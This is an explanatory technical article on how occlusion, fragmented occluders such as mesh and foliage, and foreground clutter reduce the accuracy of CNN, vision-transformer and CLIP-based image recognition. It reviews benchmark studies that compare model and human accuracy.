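# Occlusion and foreground clutter as causes of error in object recognition systems

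## What are occlusion and clutter, and how does a vision model label an image?

Object recognition is the task of naming the things in an image. Computer vision systems do this in cars, wildlife cameras and photo libraries, and the objects in their images are often partly covered by something else. For example, a photograph taken from indoors might show a small bird through a window screen. A branch crosses the bird's breast, the tip of its tail lies outside the frame, and a seed feeder hangs beside it. A person looking at the photograph sees one whole bird that continues behind the branch. Psychologists use the term amodal completion for perceiving a partly covered object as whole.

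The photograph combines four conditions that should be distinguished. An occluder is anything between the camera and the object that covers part of the object in the image. The branch is a solid occluder because it covers one continuous area. The screen produces fragmented occlusion, in which many small or thin pieces cover the object with gaps between them. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* (Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues, 2024) calls this diffuse occlusion and gives fences and leaves as examples. Partial occlusion is the general term for any case where part of the object is covered and part remains visible, so it includes both the branch and the screen. *The Problem of Fragmented Occlusion in Object Detection* (Pegoraro and Pflugfelder, 2020) uses the term more narrowly, for ordinary solid occlusion, and treats foliage as a separate problem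 because it may leave no single recognisable part of the object in clear view.

The edge of the frame also cuts off part of the bird, but it puts nothing in its place. The branch and the screen replace bird pixels with their own. The feeder is foreground clutter, meaning other things in front of or beside the object, whether or not they cover it. In this photograph it covers none of the bird and only adds pixels. Added pixels might matter as much as missing ones because of how the model computes a label.

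### From pixels to a label in a convolutional network

A digital image is a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. A convolutional network (CNN) processes this grid in several layers. The first layer applies filters, which are small squares of learned weights, across the grid. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products, so the result is large where the image resembles the pattern in the filter. The network then typically sets negative results to zero before passing the results to the next layer, which applies its own filters to them.

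*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet, a family of CNNs whose input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The first filters are 7 pixels square, so each output is a weighted sum of 147 numbers (49 pixels in three colours). A filter placed over the edge of the branch adds bark and feathers into one sum, and no later step can separate the two exactly. The layers shrink the grid in stages, to 112 cells on a side, then 56, 28, 14 and finally 7. In the 34-layer version, each of the 49 remaining cells holds 512 numbers, one for the strength of each learned feature at that place.

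Those features respond to different patterns at different depths. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, traced features in an eight-layer CNN back to the image patterns that activated them most strongly. The second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour, the third to textures (including mesh patterns), the fourth to parts such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to entire objects. A network of this kind may therefore have features that respond to a window screen itself.

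Each unit in a CNN depends only on a limited region of the image, its receptive field. One 3-by-3 filter covers 3 pixels across, two in succession cover 5, and three cover 7. Shrinking the grid between layers makes the region grow much faster. A final cell centred on the bird's head can therefore be influenced by the branch lower down. But Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) point out in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that central pixels reach the unit by many more paths through the layers than outlying pixels do, so influence falls away from the centre roughly along a bell curve.

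The last step turns 49 cells into one label. ResNet averages each feature over all the cells, then computes a score for every label as a weighted sum of the averages. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, showed that one can reorder this sum and read it cell by cell. Leaving out a constant term:

score for "bird" = average, over all 49 cells, of (weight of feature 1 for "bird" × strength of feature 1 in that cell + the same for feature 2, and so on)

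That average includes every cell, even those over the branch and the feeder. Depending on the learned weights, these cells may raise the "bird" score, lower it or barely change it, but the formula has no term that marks a cell as belonging to something else. The averaging also discards position. *Network In Network* (2013), which proposed the operation, states that it "sums out the spatial information". A final function, the softmax, converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and the model outputs the label with the largest number.

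The weights come from training, which usually starts with ImageNet, a collection of photographs with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. Each training step compares the network's output with the correct label and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. Many researchers also use augmentation, altering the training images so that the model learns to cope with the change. For instance, Cutout pastes a grey box over part of the image, and CutMix pastes in a piece of another photograph.

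### From pixels to a label in a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and lets each patch draw on the others through an operation called attention. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, adapted the design from language models, with patches in the place of words. An image 224 pixels square, cut into patches of 16 by 16, yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches. (The patch size appears in model names: ViT-L/16 is the "Large" model with 16-pixel patches.)

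Each patch has 256 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a list of 768 numbers. The network multiplies this list by a learned matrix to get a vector, then adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position. If a patch contains both feathers and screen wire, both go into the same vector. The network also includes an extra vector, the class token, which corresponds to no part of the image and eventually carries the information for the label.

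Attention then updates all 197 vectors. From each one, the network computes three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value. To update the patch that shows the bird's eye, the network compares that patch's query with all 197 keys, including the patch's own. A softmax turns these comparisons into weights that add up to one, and the weighted sum of all the values feeds into the patch's new vector. Each layer runs several of these operations in parallel, and the model has many layers (12 in the "Base" size). A small final layer then computes a score for each label from the class token.

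A branch enters a vision transformer as a set of patches like any others. Training can drive the attention weights on those patches very low where they don't help, although a softmax weight never reaches exactly zero. The main structural difference from a CNN is that attention can connect distant parts of the image in the first layer. A CNN's early layers combine only neighbouring pixels, so only later layers can combine information from the bird's head and tail, which are on opposite sides of the branch. The drawback, Dosovitskiy and colleagues note, is that a vision transformer has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data, whereas a CNN has the two-dimensional layout of images built into every layer.

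Standard CNNs and vision transformers compute in one direction, from pixels to label, so they cannot use a tentative label of "bird" to process the pixels around the branch a second time. In recurrent processing, later stages send signals back to earlier ones, or a stage feeds its output back into itself, so the system can refine its interpretation over time.

### Classifiers, detectors and CLIP

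The networks described so far act as classifiers, giving one label to a whole image or to a crop from it. A classifier with a fixed list of labels always has a top-scoring one, however little of the object is visible. A detector finds objects in an image and gives each a box and a label. Two-stage detectors first propose regions that may contain objects and then examine each one, while one-stage detectors predict the boxes directly. Unlike a classifier, a detector can miss an object altogether, draw its box badly, or report one object as two.

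The standard measure for scoring detectors is intersection over union, the area that the predicted box and the correct box share divided by the total area they cover together. A common rule accepts a prediction if this ratio exceeds 0.5. Suppose a hedge hides a pedestrian from the chest down, and the person who labelled the image drew the correct box around the whole body. If the detector draws a tight box around the visible head and shoulders, that box might fill 30% of the correct one, for a ratio of 0.3. The rule then counts both a missed pedestrian and a false alarm, although the detector found the right person.

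Much of the controlled research on occlusion avoids this by testing classifiers. Kassaw and colleagues took a video dataset with labelled boxes, cropped each object along its box, widened the crop to a square and added a small margin. This removes distant clutter but leaves the occluder in. It also gives the model the object's location, which a camera system in the field has to find.

CLIP, a family of models from OpenAI, classifies images without a fixed list of labels. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Each model has an image encoder, which is either a CNN or a vision transformer, and a text encoder. Both encoders turn their input into vectors of the same length. Training adjusts the encoders on large batches of pairs so that the vectors of matching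 pairs point in similar directions and those of mismatched pairs do not.

To classify the bird photograph, a user writes one text per candidate label, such as "A photo of a bird." and "A photo of a squirrel." CLIP computes the cosine similarity between the image vector and each text vector (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles) and picks the label whose text is closest. *Rethinking Expert Training for Model Merging with Prompt Learning* (2026) still gives the rule in this form. The occluder's pixels enter through the image encoder, as they do in an ordinary CNN or vision transformer, but the answer also depends on the wording and choice of the candidate texts. If the user adds "A photo of a window screen." to the list, CLIP may choose it over the bird text, because the picture does contain a screen.

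### Measuring occlusion and its cost

An object's occlusion level is the share of its area in the image that is covered. Kassaw and colleagues sort objects into three levels: nothing hidden, up to half hidden, and more than half hidden. Some papers instead report the covered share of the whole image, and the two figures can differ widely. Suppose a bird takes up 10,000 of the roughly 50,000 pixels in a 224-pixel square image, and a branch covers 12,500 pixels, or a quarter of the image. If 6,000 of those pixels fall on the bird, the occlusion level is 60%. If the branch were clear of the bird, it would still cover a quarter of the image, but the occlusion level would be zero. A result "at 50% occlusion" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the percentage refers to the object or the whole image. The occlusion level also doesn't record which part is missing or in what pattern,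 so a branch and a mesh can each hide 40% of a bird.

A model's basic score is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which its first answer is correct. Accuracy retained, which measures the effect of occlusion, is the model's accuracy on occluded images divided by its accuracy on unoccluded images. An invented example shows why both figures are necessary.

| | Unoccluded | Occluded | Accuracy retained |
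|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 63% | 70% |
| Model B | 70% | 56% | 80% |

Model A is more accurate than Model B in both conditions, so it is the better choice for a camera behind a fence. But A loses a larger share of its accuracy to occlusion, so B is more robust by this measure. A useless model can also score well on this ratio. A model that guesses at random among 20 equally common labels is 5% accurate with or without the branch, so it retains 100% of its accuracy.

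Occlusion can greatly reduce accuracy even when nothing is wrong with the model. Suppose two equally common species of sparrow differ only in a patch on the throat, and a branch hides the throat in 40% of the photographs. Even the best possible observer can only guess at the species in those photographs, and is right half the time. Its accuracy over the whole set is 60% plus half of 40%, or 80%. A drop from 100% to 80% is therefore unavoidable, but a model that drops to 65% has lost a further 15 points that a better model would have kept.

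Nobody can calculate this ceiling for real photographs, because nobody knows how much the visible pixels still reveal about the label. Kassaw and colleagues, who call a model robust if its accuracy does not fall much faster than it has to, therefore use human accuracy on the same images as a stand-in for the best possible observer. Human accuracy gives only a lower bound on the ceiling. If people name 80% of a set of covered objects correctly, the pixels, combined with what people know about the world, must be enough for at least 80%, and a model that scores well below that is not using all the available evidence. A model that matches people may still be below the ceiling, since people tire, misread instructions and forget which labels are on the list.

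## How much accuracy do models lose, and do people lose less?

In 2019, people were far more accurate than neural networks at recognising heavily occluded vehicles. *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2019) used 500 pictures of aeroplanes, bicycles, buses, cars and motorbikes from an existing dataset, whose creators had pasted two to four unrelated objects, such as animals and furniture, over each vehicle. In 77% of the pictures, these objects hid between 60% and 80% of the vehicle. The networks had learned the five categories from 4,049 photographs without occluders.

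| | Unoccluded | Occluded | Accuracy retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | not tested | 93.3% | at least 93.3% |
| Part-based network | 92.9% | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| VGG16 | 94.7% | 62.6% | 66.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1% | 54.0% | 59.9% |
| AlexNet | 89.8% | 50.0% | 55.7% |

AlexNet and VGG16 are CNNs from 2012 and 2014. Zhu and colleagues designed the part-based network themselves. It detects parts such as wheels and licence plates, then checks whether their positions fit a particular kind of vehicle. When the researchers discarded the positions in its final stage, its accuracy on occluded vehicles fell from 67.0% to 58.9%, so the layout of the visible parts was useful evidence. They didn't test people on unoccluded vehicles because they considered the task too easy. But accuracy can't exceed 100%, so people must have retained at least 93.3% of their unoccluded accuracy.

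The human score of 93.3% is less certain than it looks, because it covers only 19,341 of the 25,000 answers collected. Zhu and colleagues recruited 25 people online, gave them unlimited time and asked them to type the name of the object inside a red box. They dropped 300 answers because the images were too large for the models, and another 5,359 because the answer fitted none of the five categories or more than one. If all 5,359 had counted as wrong, the human score would have been about 73%, still above every model in the table. Counting them all as wrong would be too harsh, because nobody had told the participants what the five categories were, whereas the networks could answer only with one of the five.

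Seeing the same picture more than once may also have helped people. Twenty-five people gave an average of 1,000 answers each about 500 pictures, so some must have seen repeats.

Even if the gap was real, it might not hold for other objects or newer models. The test had only five categories, all vehicles, and the pasted occluders made scenes that a camera would rarely record. The networks were also old by 2019, as Kassaw and colleagues pointed out when they built a larger benchmark.

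### Real occlusion in video frames

Kassaw and colleagues' benchmark, Image Recognition Under Occlusion, contains about 88,000 images cropped from videos, in 23 classes that include people, cats, tigers, zebras, parrots and fish. The objects that block the view were in the scene during filming. Kassaw and colleagues split the images by video, so no individual animal or object appears in both the training and test sets.

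Every network had first been trained on ImageNet. Kassaw and colleagues then trained each one further (fine-tuned it) on the new classes, using only unoccluded crops, because earlier work suggested that training on occluded images doesn't help. Their results therefore measure how well a network that learned these classes from clear views recognizes them when they are partly covered.

The comparison with people used 552 test images, eight for each of the 23 classes at each of the three occlusion levels, or 184 images per level. Twenty observers labelled 200 images each, so about seven people saw each image. They chose labels from menus that narrowed from broad categories to specific ones, so they didn't have to remember all 23. A cross at the centre of the image showed them which object to label.

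The best model was Swin, a vision transformer from 2021 that starts with small patches and merges them in stages. Kassaw and colleagues trained this version with Mixup, an augmentation that blends two training images pixel by pixel. The last two columns give the accuracy retained, calculated from their scores.

| | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden | Retained, up to half hidden | Retained, more than half hidden |
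|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% | 91.0% | 84.5% |
| Swin with Mixup | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% | 89.0% | 82.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% | 91.5% | 77.1% |
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 67.4% | 55.4% | 89.3% | 73.4% |

People lose accuracy too. They misidentify one in five objects that are more than half hidden, compared with about one in twenty that are fully visible.

The gap between people and Swin trained with Mixup is 0.7 points without occlusion, 2.5 points when up to half the object is hidden and 2.8 points when more than half is. The paper's text gives the last two gaps as about 3% and 3.5%, which roughly matches their size as percentages of the human score. With 184 images per level, 2.8 points is about five images, so a different sample of images could plausibly remove the gap or double it. Swin with Mixup was also the best of 14 combinations of model and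 training method. Without Mixup, Swin scored 74.4% on the most heavily occluded images, 5.6 points below people.

The older CNNs are much further behind people, by 21 to 25 points when more than half the object is hidden. But they are already about 19 points behind on unoccluded objects, so occlusion accounts for only a small part of the gap. When up to half the object is hidden, ResNet-50 keeps about the same share of its accuracy as people do. The older networks lose a larger share than people only under heavier occlusion.

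These ratios can mislead when the sample is small. On the 552 images, ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, scored 67.4% with nothing hidden and 61.4% with more than half hidden, so it retained 91% of its accuracy, more than people did. On the full test set of about 26,400 images, it scored 80.0% and 47.7%, retaining 60%.

All the models lose more accuracy on the full test set than on the images that people labelled. Swin with Mixup falls from 89.4% to 76.0% when up to half the object is hidden and to 59.7% when more than half is. ResNet-50 falls from 79.3% to 65.1% and then 46.8%. At the heaviest level of occlusion, Swin keeps 67% of its accuracy on the full test set, compared with 82% on those images that people labelled.

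The difference probably comes largely from how Kassaw and colleagues chose the 552 images. To isolate the effect of occlusion, they excluded small or blurred images, setting the thresholds so that the best models would be about 90% accurate on unoccluded objects. Their near-tie between people and Swin therefore applies to large, sharp crops. Nobody labelled the full test set by eye, so it's unclear whether people would also do much worse on occluded objects that are small or blurred.

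The gap between people and Swin also depends on the occluder. Kassaw and colleagues found a wider gap in separate experiments with lines and grids.

Kassaw and colleagues conclude that a model's accuracy on clear images predicts its accuracy on occluded ones, and that none of the models has an advantage specific to occlusion. In their full results, Swin with Mixup loses 29.7 points between no occlusion and the heaviest level, while ResNet-50 and VGG-16 lose 32.5 each. The ranking of the models hardly changes. Swin retains a larger share of its accuracy, but mainly because it starts from a higher score and loses a similar number of points.

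CompositionalNet, built to separate objects from occluders, scored lowest on the full set at every level of occlusion, with 32.1% on the most heavily occluded objects.

The benchmark may overstate the accuracy of both people and models, because an animal in a crowd often has another of its own kind in front of it. If one sheep covers most of another, a person or model can look only at the animal in front, answer "sheep", and be marked correct. The labels don't identify these cases, so they can't be removed from the scores.

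The benchmark appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in the journal *Pattern Recognition* in March 2026. In the journal version, *Are deep learning models robust to partial object occlusion*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues still place vision transformers "modestly below human accuracy". The newest model designs they compare date from 2021.

### Which observers to count

The human scores in the benchmark come from 18 people, after Kassaw and colleagues removed the two weakest observers. They compared each person with others who had labelled the same images, so that nobody was penalized for getting a difficult set, and then applied a standard statistical rule for outliers.

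Removing the weakest people from the comparison makes sense if the human results are meant to represent the best possible observer. But it biases the comparison against the model if the question is whether the model can match a typical person.

Excluding the two observers probably had little effect on the main result. They made up a tenth of the group, so including them would lower the human average by about a tenth of the amount by which they scored below the others. To close the 2.8-point gap at the heaviest level of occlusion, they would need to have scored about 28 points below the others on those images. Scoring 7 points below would erase the 0.7-point gap on unoccluded objects, but that gap is too small to mean much.

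The human score is also biased in the other direction, because it averages individual answers and so counts every slip against people. A majority vote among the seven or so people who saw each image would probably be more accurate, and closer to the ceiling that Kassaw and colleagues were trying to estimate.

People might also lose points because they confuse closely related labels, such as "bird", "parrot" and "poultry". When Kassaw and colleagues merged such labels and recalculated the scores, the difference between people and Swin hardly changed.

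### People with a fraction of a second

The observers in these tests had plenty of time. Zhu and colleagues set no time limit, and Kassaw and colleagues chose 200 images as a set that would take about an hour, or 18 seconds per image. Some models can be more accurate than people who see an image only briefly.

Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion*, showed 27 people ImageNet photographs for 200 milliseconds each, followed by a masking pattern. They chose among 16 categories, such as "dog" and "car". Circular masks at random positions left 7% to 100% of the image visible, so the percentages refer to the whole image, not the object. Tousi and colleagues then ran 24 networks on the same images.

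People and networks all did well on fully visible photographs. Under occlusion, most networks trained only on images lost accuracy steeply, while several trained on images paired with text scored higher than people. Tousi and colleagues call these vision-language models, meaning CLIP-type image encoders fine-tuned to output ImageNet labels, not chatbots that accept images.

Tousi and colleagues suggest that language helps these models infer the hidden parts of objects. The size of the training set is another possible explanation, because one network trained on more than 100 million images without text also outscored people. The fine-tuned encoders receive no text when they label a photograph, so any benefit from language must have come during training.

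The result suggests that the best encoders of this type can recognise an object behind circular masks more accurately than a person can at first glance. It doesn't show that people are worse at recognising occluded objects in general. Tousi and colleagues note that a glance of 200 milliseconds probably limited how much people could use context.

*Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (King, Aminoff and Leeds, 2026) found that people can still do quite well when they see an occluded object only briefly. For 150 milliseconds, participants saw an object behind horizontal lines that covered about half of it. They then saw an unoccluded object for another 150 milliseconds and judged whether the two belonged to the same class. Accuracy was 93.0% without lines and between 85.5% and 87.4% with them, depending on their colour.

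Guessing would give 50% accuracy on this task. Counting only accuracy above that level, people retained 83% to 87%, compared with 92% to 94% of their total accuracy. King and colleagues also screened their participants strictly, keeping 165 of the 240 people they recruited and excluding anyone who answered fewer than 75% of the trials correctly.

King and colleagues tested people and networks on the same 80 photographs, but each network had to choose from 1,000 labels, so the scores can't show whether people or networks lose more accuracy. King and colleagues used the scores to compare how people and networks responded to the colour of the lines.

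### The same score with different mistakes

Average accuracy depends on which occluders the test includes, and two observers with the same average can fail on different occluders. Coggan and Tong (2024), in *Naturalistic dataset augmentations lead to more human-like recognition of occluded objects*, therefore compared the pattern of accuracy across many occluders as well as overall accuracy.

Thirty people viewed 752 greyscale photographs in eight categories, each for 100 milliseconds. Some photographs were unoccluded, and the rest had one of nine types of occluder over the object, such as bars, polka dots or mud splashes. The occluders were black or white and left the object at one of six levels of visibility. Eight types were computer-generated, and the ninth used the outlines of photographed objects.

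Coggan and Tong measured how human-like a network was by correlating its accuracy with people's accuracy across occluder types and colours. The correlation is high if the same occluders are difficult for both people and the network, even if the network is much less accurate overall.

In earlier work on the same benchmark, the same researchers had found that training CNNs on artificial occluders raised accuracy but made this pattern less human-like. *Naturalistic dataset augmentation and self-supervised learning lead to more human-like recognition* (2024), a conference abstract, reports that finding and a new experiment, in which they trained copies of one CNN on ImageNet with different occluders added to the training images. Artificial occluders again raised accuracy. They also made the network agree better with people image by image, but worse across occluder types.

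The result for artificial occluders is slightly different in their longer paper from the same year, where the correlation across types did not change significantly. So we can't be certain that this training makes a network less human-like. Accuracy rose, but the pattern across occluder types did not move closer to the human one in any of the three analyses.

Training on the outlines of natural objects made the pattern more human-like, and keeping the objects' original textures improved it further. Even then, the network accounted for only about half of the variation in human accuracy that a model could explain.

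Coggan and Tong note that some training occluders resembled the test occluders more than others did, and that this similarity strongly predicted the scores. Without a test on unfamiliar occluders, it's hard to tell whether the gains in accuracy reflect general robustness or training on similar shapes.

Tousi and colleagues also found differences in which categories people and models confuse. People and the models trained with text mixed up similar things, such as dogs and bears or trucks and cars. Many networks trained on images alone kept answering "clock" or "bottle", categories that share visual features with the circular masks. Even the two best models matched people's confusions only about half as well as people matched one another's. A camera system with human-level accuracy might therefore make mistakes that its users don't expect.

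### Multimodal models that answer questions

Researchers have compared people with several commercial multimodal models, which take images and text and reply in words. Most of these tests involve answering questions about the occlusion itself or what it hides, rather than naming a partly covered object.

*Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) comes closest to a test of naming. Between August and November 2024, the researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 51 tests from clinical and experimental psychology and compared their scores with those of healthy adults. The models matched or beat people at simple recognition, such as naming an object from its outline. They did far worse, relative to people, on tests of occlusion and overlap. All three scored below chance on a test of matching occluded shapes.

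The test format could explain part of this difference. The recognition tests mostly required naming, while many of the others required matching or comparing images, and some had only five trials. In one comparison that avoids the problem of format, the models named ordinary letters and shapes as well as people did, but were much less accurate when the same letters and shapes overlapped.

In *Beyond the Visible*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested 22 newer multimodal models on 4,588 multiple-choice questions. They inserted a computer-generated object into each of 1,365 photographs, either in front of the object in question or beside it. Three volunteers answered 500 questions each to provide a human score. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model.

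| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this object partly covered? | 76.7% | 96.7% | 50% |
| Which description fits the whole object? | 66.3% | 91.3% | 25% |
| What share of the object is hidden? | 32.5% | 79.0% | 25% |
| Average over all five tasks | 62.2% | 89.6% | 35% |

The models often failed to report an occlusion, and they did worse as more of the object was hidden. On average, the 22 models chose the right description of the whole object 57.3% of the time when less than 20% of it was hidden, and 36.8% of the time when at least 40% was hidden. For three models, Liu and colleagues could switch off the extended reasoning done before answering. Turning it on raised the overall score by about 5 points, which left all three well below people.

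These questions already name the object, so a low score doesn't mean the model would have mislabelled it. A model could recognise a partly covered van but misjudge how much of it is hidden. Three volunteers is a small sample, but that alone can't explain a 27-point difference.

High scores can be just as hard to interpret. In *Bridging Perception and Language* (2025), GPT-4o answered 89% of questions about amodal completion correctly and Claude 93%, close to the human average of 94%. When the researchers replaced the pictures with blank images, GPT-4o still scored 88% and Claude 90%. The models could evidently answer most of the questions from the wording and general knowledge, so their scores are weak evidence about how they process partly covered objects.

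Counting tests are harder to answer without looking at the image. In *CAPTURe* (2025), people and models counted objects when an occluder hid some of them. People's average percentage error on real photographs was 3.79%, and the models' error on the same photographs was about seven times as large. The models also counted badly when every object was visible, so occlusion wasn't the main cause of their errors. It added an average of 6.28 percentage points to their error on real photographs, and only 1.41 points for GPT-4o.

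These tests are good evidence that the multimodal models of 2024 and 2025 were worse than people at reasoning about what an occluder hides. The evidence about plain naming is much weaker, because only the overlapping letters and shapes allow a direct comparison between models and people. All the models were released before September 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### How often occlusion occurs among ordinary errors

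The tests above use images selected or altered to contain occlusion. They measure how much accuracy a model loses when an object is covered, but not how many of its errors on ordinary photographs involve an occluder. To address this, *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) annotated all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing.

A trained annotator compared each photograph with three typical examples of the same class and marked which of 16 factors made it different. These factors included an object in front of the target, a person in front of it, another prominent object in the picture, and a partial view, where the frame cuts off part of the target. Annotators could mark several factors, so Youbi Idrissi and colleagues used the annotators' written comments to pick one main factor per photograph.

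They then compared the errors of 2,200 models. For each factor, they calculated an error ratio:

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on photographs with the factor) ÷ (1 − accuracy on all photographs)

A ratio of 1 means the model errs on these photographs at its usual rate. A ratio of 2 means it errs twice as often or, equivalently, that the factor is twice as common among the model's errors as in the whole dataset.

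One vision transformer had an overall accuracy of 84%, or an error rate of 16%. Its error rate was between 2.02 and 2.11 times as high on photographs where the main factor was occlusion, unusual texture or an unusual subtype of a class (such as a minivan among cars). For occlusion, this means it mislabelled about 33% of the photographs.

The doubled error rate applies to only 80 of the 50,000 photographs, those in which an object in front of the target was the main factor. If the model gets a third of those wrong, they account for about 27 of its roughly 8,000 errors. With so few photographs, chance alone could put the ratio of error rates anywhere from about 1.4 to 2.7.

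Occlusion is therefore a small source of error on ImageNet, mainly because few ImageNet photographs contain it. Annotators marked an object as blocking the target at all in only 219 of 50,000 photographs, and in 69 of 12,000 training photographs. These counts may be too low, since annotators marked only differences from the typical examples. But they suggest that ImageNet provides few partly hidden objects for training a network, and that a high ImageNet score is poor evidence that the network can recognize them.

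Clutter had a similar effect in some models. A ResNet-50 trained on labelled images had an error ratio of about 2.0 when another prominent object was the main factor. For SimCLR, a CNN that first learns from images without labels, the ratio was about 1.2. The difference is tentative because only 41 photographs had another object as the main factor.

Most models did comparatively well on partial views, where the frame cuts off part of the target, although this also removes evidence. One likely reason is that standard training uses random crops of each photograph, so the training images include many cut-off objects. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with more aggressive cropping, partial views became less common among its errors.

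Some of the recorded errors may be correct answers, because ImageNet contains wrong labels. If a photograph shows a dog behind a chair and ImageNet calls it "chair", a model that answers "dog" is marked wrong for a reasonable answer. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues checked the validation set's original labels against new ones made by other researchers, and found that the original labels were least accurate for the same factors on which the models did worst. They offer wrong labels as a possible explanation for the models' shared weaknesses, but did not work out how much of the excess error these labels explain, so the true error ratio for occlusion might be lower than 2.

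The models in ImageNet-X date from 2022 or earlier. Those trained on larger datasets were more accurate on every factor, whereas methods meant to improve robustness, such as CutMix, made no significant difference. The best models had already closed the gap for targets with a person in front of them, but not for targets behind another object. In Tousi and colleagues' later results, the networks that outscored people had also been trained on datasets far larger than ImageNet. Controlled comparisons have been slower to change, and in 2026 King and colleagues still tested ImageNet-trained versions of older designs such as VGG, ResNet, ViT and Swin.

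## Why do mesh, fences and foliage do more harm than a solid object?

Wire, mesh and leaves usually reduce a model's accuracy more than a solid object that hides the same share of the target. They leave few large pieces of the target visible and spread their own pixels and edges across all of it. In their main comparison, Kassaw and colleagues found that the vision transformer Swin scored within 3 points of people on naturally occluded objects. It fell further behind when the researchers drew grids and lines over the images.

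### A measure of how broken up an occluder is

Kassaw and colleagues call the relevant property diffuseness and define it as the average share of an occluding pixel's neighbours that are not occluders. This share is zero for a pixel deep inside a solid box, where all the neighbours are occluders, and higher for a pixel on a thin wire, which has clear pixels on both sides.

The measure is easy to calculate for a checkerboard whose dark squares are the occluder. Let each square be s pixels on a side, and count four neighbours for each pixel (above, below, left and right). One dark square has s² pixels, and these have 4s² neighbours between them, counting repeats. Of those neighbours, 4s lie just outside the square, and all of them are clear. Therefore:

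diffuseness = 4s ÷ 4s² = 1/s

This gives 1 for one-pixel squares, 0.25 for four-pixel squares and 0.0625 for sixteen-pixel squares. (If diagonal neighbours counted too, the one-pixel board would score 0.5, because its dark squares touch at the corners.) The same reasoning gives 1/(2w) for a long straight line w pixels wide. A wire 2 pixels wide scores 0.25, the same as the four-pixel checkerboard, while a single box 100 pixels square scores 0.01.

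Diffuseness depends on resolution. Photographing the same fence at twice the resolution makes each wire twice as many pixels wide, which halves the score. The measure also ignores the size of the gaps. Wires 10 pixels apart hide far more of the object than wires 50 pixels apart but get the same score, so a diffuseness score means little without the occlusion level.

### Tests with artificial patterns

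Kassaw and colleagues ran two experiments with grey occluders drawn over unoccluded images from their benchmark. The first compared solid boxes, right-angled lines and grids, and oblique lines and grids, all at random sizes and spacings. At higher occlusion levels, Swin was nearly as accurate as people when a box hid part of the object, but clearly less accurate than people when lines did.

They put the gap at about 9% for the heaviest cover, where the pattern hid 70% to 90% of the object. Their wording doesn't make clear whether 9% is the gap between people and Swin when lines cover the object, or how much larger that gap is than the one for boxes. The gap for boxes was so small that the two readings give similar figures, and both are well above the 2.8 points in the main comparison.

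The second experiment used regular patterns of grey squares with sides of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 pixels, covering 25%, 50% or 75% of the image. The squares stand apart at 25% coverage, form a checkerboard at 50%, and join into a mesh with square holes at 75%. Squares of 4 pixels or less widened the gap between people and Swin. The gap narrowed with squares of 8 pixels or more, and almost disappeared at 16 pixels.

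The human scores in both experiments come from very few answers. In each experiment, five people labelled 50 images apiece, for a total of 250 answers. If the images in the first experiment were spread evenly over three kinds of occluder at four levels, each condition had about 21 images, so a gap of 9 points amounts to about two images. The second experiment had 15 conditions, with about 17 images each. Both experiments show the same overall pattern, so it is less likely to be due to chance, but the exact size of the gap is very uncertain.

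Kassaw and colleagues justify using artificial occluders by showing that models rank in much the same order with them as with real ones. But the loss of accuracy can differ. When more than half of the object was hidden, Swin with Mixup was 75.8% accurate on objects behind white boxes and only 59.7% on objects behind real occluders. The results for grey lines are therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a model would lose on objects behind a real fence.

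Larger numbers, though without human observers, come from van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*. They tested CLIP-type models on 18 classes of military vehicle, such as the T-72 and the Leopard 2, with about 30 test images per class. They covered each image with grey in steps of 5%, from nothing to the whole image, in five patterns:

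- snow, made of dots 1 to 3 pixels across
- rain, made of near-vertical streaks
- a slide, which covers the image from left to right like a closing door
- six evenly spaced vertical bars
- random cells of a 10-by-10 grid, each about 22 pixels wide

Their robustness score is the average accuracy over all levels of cover, divided by the accuracy on clear images. No model can reach 100% because the last image is entirely grey.

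| | Clear accuracy | Snow | Rain | Slide | Bars | Grid cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50x4 (2021) | 34.8% | 38.2% | 32.6% | 72.2% | 50.0% | 48.9% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (2021) | 31.0% | 50.2% | 45.9% | 75.0% | 60.6% | 57.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (2021) | 34.8% | 60.0% | 54.7% | 74.8% | 54.5% | 64.5% |
| PE-Core ViT-L/14 (2025) | 81.0% | 60.4% | 62.2% | 78.8% | 81.1% | 76.7% |
| PE-Core ViT-G/14 (2025) | 88.5% | 71.4% | 69.3% | 78.6% | 83.7% | 80.1% |

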